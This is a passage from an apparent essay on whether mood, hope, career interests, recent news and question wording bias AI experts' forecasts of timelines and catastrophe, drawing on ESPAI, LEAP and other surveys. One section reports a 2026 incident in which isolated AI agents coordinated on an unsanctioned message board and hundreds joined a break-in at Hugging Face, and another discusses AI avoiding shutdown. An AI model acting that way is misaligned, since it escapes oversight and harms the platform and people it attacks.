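Ed deHaan, Joshua Madsen and Joseph Piotroski studied a milder influence, the weather, in *Do Weather-Induced Moods Affect the Processing of Earnings News?* (2017). They compared analysts in different places who were covering the same earnings announcement. Those who had unpleasant weather were slower or less likely to respond than those who had pleasant weather. Large surveys, however, have found no reliable effect of weather on how satisfied people are with their lives. Perhaps bad weather makes people less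 active without changing their opinions much. If so, an expert's bad mood might affect whether she answers an AI survey more than it affects the numbers she gives.

These three studies inferred people's feelings from where they were and what had happened nearby, rather than measuring them directly. Hurricanes, attacks and rain are local, so the researchers could compare the people affected with similar professionals elsewhere. This kind of comparison isn't possible for AI news, which reaches experts in every city on the same day.

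### How AI experts see risks and benefits

In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to judge 71 scenarios of what AI might do, in areas from health care to warfare. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky, more useful and better overall than the public did. In judging how good or bad a scenario was, the public gave its risk about half as much weight as its benefit, while the experts gave it about a third as much.

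If experts like AI more than other people do, the affect heuristic would lead them to rate its risk lower and its benefit higher. We would expect the same ratings if experts know more about what AI can do and how its failures can be fixed. The weights people gave risk and benefit in reaching an overall verdict don't distinguish between these explanations, because someone could give risk little weight even if her estimates of risk and benefit were completely independent.

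In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed a much larger survey, which 4,260 researchers answered in the summer of 2024. Of these, 87% said AI's benefits outweighed or roughly equaled its risks, and 9% said the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of AI's possible negative effects, so they differed mostly about benefits. If a general liking for AI were shaping the researchers' views, it should have made the harms seem smaller too, although ticking a harm on a list doesn't show how serious someone thinks it is.

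The survey also had an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in public debate. It suggests that most researchers do not work in dread of human extinction.

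But the 3.4% is a share of people, not a probability of extinction like the 5% median in ESPAI. A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance and still name job losses as her main worry because she considers them almost certain. The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Separate categories covered alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want (4.0%), very advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Counting these as related fears brings the total to at most about 10%, because one answer could go into several categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure leaves out the worries about control.

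Like the ESPAI answers, two other results give reason to doubt that a single overall feeling about AI determines each researcher's views. In Luye Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, summarized by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. The other result is that researchers who think artificial general intelligence is inevitable were more likely than those who disagree to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. If simple fear drove their answers, they would presumably not want to hurry. The affect heuristic could still operate on a smaller scale, for instance by making an expert who enjoys medical AI underrate its dangers.

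### Why do experts disagree about catastrophe?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but the survey asked for agreement with statements on a 5-point scale and did not collect probabilities. Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters, one held by people who saw AI as a tool that its users can control and the other by people who saw it as an agent that might escape control.

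Views differed a lot by occupation. The table gives average agreement, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

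Field's study included only about ten safety researchers and 18 people from industry, so the exact averages are uncertain. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is large enough to take seriously, but many of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that supported the study and may not be typical of safety researchers in general.

Field's preferred explanation is that experts differ in how much they know about AI safety. Those who knew more of its ideas tended to be more concerned. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who were more familiar with it were less inclined to believe that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI (correlation of −0.30) or that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23). Field suggests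 that some skepticism may come from not having read the research.

Other explanations fit the correlations just as well. Worry could lead to familiarity, since someone who already fears AI has more reason to read about instrumental convergence than someone who finds the subject silly. Or a student might join a research group where everyone discusses AI risk, and pick up the vocabulary, the arguments and the anxiety together. Field's correlations are also modest. A correlation of −0.30 means that familiarity is associated with only about 9% of the variation in the belief.

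The same problem affects any attempt to show that feelings drive experts' estimates by comparing worried experts with calm ones. Suppose a survey found that experts who feel more dread give higher probabilities of extinction. Anyone who concludes after careful study that extinction has a 30% chance will probably feel dread as a result, so we would see that correlation even if feelings had no effect on the estimates. Asking about mood and risk several times would help a little, because researchers could see which changed first, but new evidence could still change both.

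Differences in who responds can even create a correlation that doesn't exist among experts in general. Suppose fear of AI and enthusiasm for it are unrelated, but only experts who feel at least one of them strongly reply. Respondents without much fear will then mostly be enthusiasts, so fear and enthusiasm will be negatively correlated in the survey. This is a realistic concern with response rates of about 10% in Field's survey and 7.6% in O'Donovan's.

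### Hope, careers and wishes

Experiments support hope as a source of forecasting error at least as strongly as fear, though public debate about bias in AI forecasts tends to focus on fear. In *Hope Over Experience* (2011), Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor had American football fans predict games every week for a season. The fans were too optimistic about the teams they liked, even though they could earn money for accuracy and saw the results every Sunday. They were just as optimistic after four months as after four weeks. AI experts who hope for a certain future have neither the financial incentive nor the frequent feedback.

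Interests that people did not choose can also change their forecasts. For *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and colleagues randomly assigned students to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a real lawsuit over a traffic accident. The students then predicted the judge's award, with a bonus for coming close. Among those who learned their role before reading the case, plaintiffs predicted about $18,600 more than defendants. Among those who learned it only after reading, the gap was about $6,900. All the students read the same documents, so the larger gap suggests that those who already had a side interpreted the evidence in its favor.

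This experiment matters for AI because most experts learned their "role" long ago. They read each new safety result with a personal stake in what it shows. Researchers at AI companies have salaries and shares that depend on AI continuing, and safety researchers have jobs that depend on the danger being real. Slovic described a similar pattern among toxicologists in *Trust, Emotion, Sex, Politics, and Science* (1999). Those employed by industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. People may choose employers who share their views, so employment need not have caused the difference.

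The evidence on AI researchers is mixed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that those working in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. About 2% of researchers in universities and research organizations named environmental harm as their main worry, compared with almost nobody in companies. However, company researchers were more likely to name job losses (9% against 7%), even though this reflects badly on their own products. According to Karanam, the share most worried about existential risk was similar in companies and universities. Career interest may therefore affect some answers more than others, or people may answer an anonymous survey more candidly than they talk at work.

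Timelines can also be tested for wishful thinking. A popular theory holds that people predict advanced AI will arrive just in time to save them from old age. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 95 predictions published over several decades. They compared each predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy and found no sign that predictions clustered just before death. Many predictions fell 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. This might reflect a wish for AI that is soon enough to be exciting but too late to prove the forecaster wrong while anyone remembers. It might also reflect a habit of using round numbers.

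Field also asked experts when they would like AGI to arrive, so their wishes can be compared with their beliefs. Experts who wanted it sooner were no less likely to say that it was "too far away to be worth worrying about" (a correlation of 0.09, which is not statistically significant). But that statement combines a timeline with a view about worry, so it measures neither well. Wishes were more clearly related to beliefs about safety. Experts who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 out of 5 to the claim that we can always turn off misbehaving AIs, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. Some of them may have believed in the off switch because they wanted AGI. But the belief could also have led to the wish, which would be reasonable, since anyone who thinks a technology is easy to switch off has less reason to delay it.

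### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment that changed AI experts' moods and then measured their forecasts of AI timelines or the probability of catastrophe. Such an experiment would give the most direct evidence of whether mood distorts AI surveys.

The closest evidence comes from another part of Field's survey, in which participants rated nine statements about AI, read a randomly chosen passage and then rated the statements again. There were four passages: a vivid near-future scenario from *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner; a more sober explanation by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies in general; and an ordinary WIRED article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but neither this change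 nor the differences between the passages were statistically significant.

This result is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that one dramatic article could move a whole panel. Some experts seem to resist drama, and one complained that a passage contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. With answers this varied, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the 5-point scale. Rating the statements twice makes the test more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect a small effect, which could still matter a great deal for a probability as low as 1%.

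The passages also differed in both argument and emotional tone, so even a large effect would not have shown that emotion caused it. A better test would change only the experts' moods, for instance with a sad or cheerful film clip. It would need many more participants than Field had, and they would be hard to recruit because AI researchers are busy and mostly ignore surveys.

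## Do AI forecasts overreact to recent events?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between two rounds of ESPAI. In the summer before the release, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In October 2023, they gave the same chance by 2047. Their 50% date for the automation of every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% date for all tasks had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

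Answers about concrete tasks shifted by much less than thirteen years, although a shift that large so soon after a famous product launch looks like overreaction. Both rounds asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and building a payment-processing website. The 50% dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

Some of the change surely reflects evidence. A researcher who had thought fluent conversation was a decade away had good reason to bring other dates forward after using ChatGPT. Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating from those estimates gives a median of 19 years to human level, fairly close to the 24 years they gave when asked directly. The date of 2047 is therefore consistent with what they said about their own research, although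 an excited researcher might overstate both their area's progress and how soon AI will reach human level.

Vividness could also have contributed, because every respondent could try ChatGPT and remember what it did. But general excitement or alarm should have changed other answers too, and some important ones stayed the same. In both rounds, the median respondent gave even odds that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct, meaning that AI systems would take over research and greatly speed up technology. The median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% both times. ChatGPT seems to have affected researchers' timelines for advanced AI more than their estimates of its danger.

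A small change in belief can also move a distant date a long way. Suppose a researcher thinks that full automation, if it hasn't already arrived, has the same probability h of arriving each year. She reaches 50% after about 0.69/h years. The 50% date was 142 years away in 2022, which corresponds to a yearly chance of about 0.49%, and 93 years away in 2023, which corresponds to about 0.74%. A rise of a quarter of a percentage point therefore brings the date almost half a century closer. For the question about all tasks, the yearly chance would have risen from about 1.8% to 2.8%. Both chances rose by about half in relative terms, which is still a substantial change of mind.

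ESPAI's exact dates are not very reliable. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that they come from fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and both steps require judgment calls. About half of the respondents gave probabilities for set years, usually no more than 50 years ahead, so the 2116 date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. ESPAI also draws a new sample each time, so it can show that researchers as a group gave earlier dates, but not how much any one of them changed their mind.

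### The same people, nine months later

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly. Its experts include computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy think tank researchers, and the panel also has about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century") and agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium").

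The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

Almost as many people moved sharply down as sharply up, whereas we would expect few to move sharply down if a shared fright or burst of enthusiasm had driven these changes. But one level is a wide margin, since it separates credit cards from electricity. A panelist could double the chance that AI will matter as much as agriculture and still count as unchanged. The scale also measures importance, whether good or bad, so it is a poor measure of dread.

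It's also hard to know how far the panelists should have moved. AI improved a lot in those nine months, so a rise of 0.2 could be too much, too little or about right. The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts, perhaps because they had started lower and were catching up. To judge whether a reaction was too large, it helps to have forecasts from just before and just after a single event, and an outcome to compare them with.

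### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced its o3 model while AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, was running a forecasting survey. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the 421 respondents' predictions for the end of 2025. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best AI score on it had been 2% until OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 24%.

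By the end of 2025, the best score on FrontierMath was 40.7%. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. The median must therefore have risen by about 40 points, from about 11% to about 51%, when a rise of about 30 would have been correct.

Epoch AI calls this slight overupdating, and its analyst says he made the same mistake. He had expected a score clearly above 50% and thought even 75% was reasonable. Still, the forecasts made after the announcement were much more accurate than those made before it. Someone who dismissed o3 as hype and stayed at 11% would have done far worse than someone who overreacted.

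Part of the overshoot also came from a difference in testing. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, but the question depended on Epoch AI's, in which o3 never scored above about 19%. Forecasters who trusted the published number started from too high a baseline, whether or not it excited them. The groups that forecast before and after the announcement also contained different people. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people forecast before it and 275 afterwards, and the news may have attracted people who were already more optimistic about AI's abilities.

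The table compares the survey's overall medians, which combine forecasts from before and after o3, with what happened.

| What respondents predicted | Value they started from | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a strong human score) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
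| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The overall forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, but this was partly luck, because one group's forecasts were much too low and offset those of a larger group, which were somewhat too high. Forecasts on the other questions show no consistent sign of excitement, since respondents overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified but underestimated it on OSWorld and Cybench.

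We might expect these respondents to overestimate AI progress, since half of them expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Yet they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Outdated information explains some of these errors. Binksmith and colleagues had told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35% because they did not know that another model had already reached 45%. The revenue baseline was also several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that even an up-to-date baseline, combined with the fastest growth rate that most respondents considered, would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

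Respondents' largest proportional overestimate was of public worry about technology, which they expected to reach more than three times its actual level. People who worry about AI may find it easy to imagine that everyone else soon will. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the AI research benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later, so there is no sign that early timelines made people worse at forecasting the next year.

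### How much should a forecast move?

Most important AI questions will not resolve within a year. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin describe a test for overreaction that uses only the forecasts, without waiting for outcomes. Someone who changes her mind for good reasons should, on average, become more certain. If her forecasts swing back and forth and she ends up as unsure as she began, she has probably been reacting to news that contained little information.

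Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. This is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof is short. Let p be her forecast today and q her forecast tomorrow, which she does not yet know. If she expected q to be higher than p on average, she should already have raised p. So E[q] = p, where E stands for the average over everything she thinks might happen. Her expected movement is

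E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2pE[q] + p² = E[q²] − p².

The expected fall in her uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − E[q] + E[q²] = E[q²] − p².

The two are equal for one day, and adding up the days shows that they are equal over any period.

For example, suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance that a certain AI system will cause a serious accident this decade. Tomorrow she will see the results of a safety test. A bad result would move her to 50% and a good one to 5%. For these to average 20%, the chance of a bad result must be one in three. Her expected movement is ⅓ × 0.30² + ⅔ × 0.15² = 0.045. Her uncertainty is 0.16 today and will average 0.115 tomorrow, so on average it also falls by 0.045.

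Now suppose that instead she jumps to 50% after a frightening incident, drops back to 20% as news coverage fades, and rises to 40% after another incident. Her movement is 0.30² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.22, while her uncertainty has risen by 0.08, from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% expects a total movement of only 0.16 by the time the question resolves, including the final jump to 0% or 100%. Her movement already exceeds that.

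This doesn't prove that she overreacted. The first incident may have been strong evidence, and she may have returned to 20% because investigators showed that the reports were wrong. The equality holds only on average, so the test needs many forecasts on questions that depend on different news. Three hundred panelists who answer one question about AI all see the same headlines, so their combined answers are closer to one path than to 300.

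Even clear excess movement would not show that emotion caused it, because random error can produce it too. Suppose a panelist's real belief stays at 20%, but she can't remember her last answer, and each new answer lands above or below 20% at random with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each change between surveys then adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to her movement on average, while her uncertainty stays about the same. After ten surveys she would have an excess of about 0.045 without any frightening news. A calm person would also show too much movement if she ignored base rates, such as how rarely similar alarms have led to disaster.

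Nobody appears to have published this test for AI forecasts. It would require repeated answers from the same people to questions whose wording and deadline stay the same. ESPAI surveys different people each time. LEAP's published comparison covers only two points in time, summer 2025 and spring 2026, and gives averages rather than individual answers.

### Alarm that forecasters can see coming

The proof assumes that a forecaster can't predict which way she will change her mind. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that many people who think about AI can predict this. They accept in the abstract that AI might become very powerful and dangerous, but the danger doesn't feel real to them yet, so they can foresee that they will worry more once such systems exist. Carlsmith noticed that impressive new AI systems made him more worried, even though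 he had studied the risk for years and had expected roughly that kind of progress.

If a rational forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance now and trusts her future judgment, she can give at most a 2% chance to her estimate ever reaching 50%, because 2% × 50% already accounts for the full 1%. Someone who says 1% today but thinks she may well say 50% in a few years should raise her estimate now rather than wait until the risk feels greater.

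Carlsmith's argument makes overreaction harder to identify. When a forecast jumps after an event, the new forecast may be too high because the forecaster is frightened, or the old one may have been too low because the danger had not felt real.

However, the argument works only if the forecaster trusts her later judgment. If she expects a dramatic incident to make her panic, her future panic is no reason to raise her estimate now.

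### The events of 2026

A vivid and informative event occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

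LEAP had asked experts about AI disasters shortly before, in a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts also gave a 0.3% chance by 2030, and a 2% chance by 2050, of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

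Suppose an expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% before the break-in. She thinks an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening by now if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The incident is twice as likely in the first case, so it should double her odds, raising her estimate to about 3.9%. On these assumptions, if she jumped to 10%, the rest of the rise would have to come from fear or something else unrelated to the evidence. If no such incident had happened, she should have lowered her estimate to about 1.2%. An expert who raises her estimate after each incident but never lowers it in quiet periods is making a mistake, even if each rise seems reasonable by itself.

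We don't know how experts reacted. LEAP's next survey, which closed on July 7, asked about AI's benefits, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The institute does not appear to have published any later answers to the catastrophe questions. In September it launched a dashboard that follows catastrophe forecasts almost in real time, but AI models make those forecasts.

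Polls of the general public can't fill the gap either. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the public's average answer on the Technological Richter Scale rose by only 0.07, much less than the superforecasters' did. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But this result concerns policy rather than probability, and a single survey cannot show whether the events of the summer changed anyone's mind.

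The AI Futures Project, a small group, has left a clearer record of how its timelines changed. It wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman within about two years. In February 2026, two of its members compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). By July they thought it was about 75%.

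The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. This bears much more directly on the forecast than the break-in does, because AI that speeds up AI research is the central mechanism in their scenario. Their update is therefore a poor example of people being swayed by a frightening story. But the estimate covers only one company, and a small group of colleagues who discuss the same evidence can easily make the same mistake. Groups are also more likely to publish an update when they have changed their minds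 a lot, so published updates will make forecasters seem more changeable than they are.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Many AI forecasts have instead reacted too little to recent progress. In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The margin is less impressive than it sounds because the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved one each and three different problems in total.

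Forecasters also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores his own forecasts as a LEAP panelist along with other people's. In August 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most panelists predicted. AI reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

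The most striking miss concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes a survey of 277 experts, conducted in August and September 2025, that asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems. Their median answer was 60% by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues, and 20% by 2030, according to Aigazine, a news site. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

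ESPAI's respondents were even further off. AI Impacts has published results from a December 2024 round with more than 1,000 researchers. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054.

An event given a 20% chance can happen without the forecast being wrong. But the errors on FrontierMath, programming, revenue and mathematics were nearly all underestimates, which would be surprising if forecasters tended to overreact to AI news. These errors are not independent, however, because AI progress was faster than expected, and one such surprise makes many forecasts wrong at once.

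Sensible reasoning can also produce forecasts that are too slow. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the previous year's faster pace or return to the older trend, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. Such forecasts will be too low whenever the faster trend continues. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred, and Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

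Forecasters can update too slowly in general and still overreact to particular events. On FrontierMath, for example, the median forecast was 30 points too low until o3 appeared, and then 10 points too high. If that pattern is common, telling experts to stay calm about the news would make their forecasts less volatile but might leave them further behind actual progress.

Underestimating the pace of progress also affects risk estimates, although none of these overtaken forecasts was about catastrophe. In the survey before the break-in, the median expert gave AI catastrophe by 2050 a 1% chance if progress to 2030 was slow and a 5% chance if it was rapid. Aigazine reports that LEAP's experts had earlier given rapid progress a 23% chance. If we treat all other progress as slow, these figures imply an overall risk of 0.23 × 5% + 0.77 × 1%, or about 1.9%, close to the 2% that experts gave. If the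 same experts now gave rapid progress a 60% chance, the result would be 3.4%. This increase of more than three-quarters would come entirely from expecting faster progress, without any greater fear of AI.

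## How far do wording, answer format and who takes part move the results?

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in wording or format that should not matter. ESPAI tests for such effects by randomly giving respondents different versions of the same question. With hundreds of researchers in each group, average mood, opinion and knowledge should be nearly the same across groups, so a large difference in answers almost certainly comes from the questions.

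In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, half the respondents saw fixed years in every timing question, and the other half saw fixed probabilities. When asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the fixed-years group gave the chance that such machines would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The fixed-probabilities group gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both groups were estimating points on the same curve, so their answers should agree. But Grace and colleagues report that the 50% date was 34 years away in the fixed-years group and 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group. AI Impacts combined the two formats and reported 2047. Using only the fixed-years answers would have put the date at 2057, and using only the others, at 2040.

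Asking about fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 round, found that format affected the answers to every forecasting question. AI Impacts has used both formats in every round, so format doesn't explain why dates moved earlier after ChatGPT, but its effect makes any single date less trustworthy. Averaging the results from both is a sensible compromise when nobody knows which format works better, but the truth may not lie in the middle. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, also splits its respondents between the two formats.

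The most likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen or thought of. If a survey asks about 10, 20 and 40 years, a researcher who is unsure about the future might answer 10%, 30% and 50%, which puts her 50% date 40 years away. If the survey had given her those probabilities instead, she might have answered 5, 15 and 30 years, because they sound like near, middle and distant dates. Each set of answers seems reasonable on its own. Neither format is more frightening, so dread is not needed to explain why one produces a date twice as far away.

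### Tasks and occupations

ESPAI's 50% date for machines outperforming people was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, about 70 years later. The gap was more than 60 years in all three rounds that Grace and colleagues compare. The gap is hard to justify because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every job.

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they point out that the questions differed in other ways. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents had to make forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

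This makes availability a plausible explanation. A respondent who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will have it in mind when answering the next question, whereas the task question doesn't prompt respondents to look for the hardest task. Feelings could also contribute, since occupations bring to mind people who could lose their careers, but the survey didn't measure this. Whatever the cause, a journalist can accurately quote the survey as giving either 2047 or 2116 for human-level AI, depending on how close they want it to sound.

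### Four questions about extinction

ESPAI's questions about catastrophe gave more consistent results. Each respondent received one of the three versions of the extinction question and a broader question. The broader question asked them to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

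| What respondents judged | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The version about loss of control had a median of 10% rather than 5%, but the share of people who answered 10% or more was only 51% rather than 47% (last column). Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of a group gives 10% or more. For groups of this size, the difference in shares is about 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If the wording about control does arouse extra dread, it had little effect on the answers.

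The broad question had a lower mean than the first extinction question, 9% compared with 16.2%, even though assuming that very capable machines will exist should, if anything, make disaster more likely. Some respondents may not have counted disempowerment as "extremely bad", and thinking about good outcomes may have calmed others. Another possible explanation is the number of answer options. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people tend to start by dividing probability equally among the options they are given and then adjust too little. That starting point is 50% for a question with two outcomes, extinction or no extinction, and 20% for a question with five.

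AI Impacts takes the similar medians as evidence that the typical researcher really sees a risk of at least 5%. The similarity shows that modest changes of wording make little difference to the median. But all four questions asked for percentages, so the results can't show what would happen if researchers were asked for a different kind of number.

### Five percent or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute tested a different number format on the public. Alongside the XPT, it surveyed 912 college graduates, who according to Bridget Williams came largely from Britain and the United States. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These figures were between those of the XPT's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and its experts (6% and 3%).

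The institute then went back to the same group and asked for their estimates as a "1-in-X" chance. The question came with a list of ten known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. These were lower than the group's earlier medians by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, respectively.

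The experiment changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a further test in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. When his team removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger says they may have been badly miscalibrated or may just have wanted to say the risk was very low. Either way, the list strongly influenced their answers.

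A percentage box can influence answers too, because it suggests whole numbers between 0 and 100. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes a survey in which 395 Americans gave median extinction risks of 1% over 50 years, 5% over 100 years and 20% over 500 years. The last two figures are roughly consistent, since a 5% risk per century adds up to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, over five centuries. But consistent answers in one format don't show that people hold a belief that would stay the same in another. The XPT's college graduates had also said 5%, and they gave a completely different answer when the format changed.

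### Would researchers change their answers as much?

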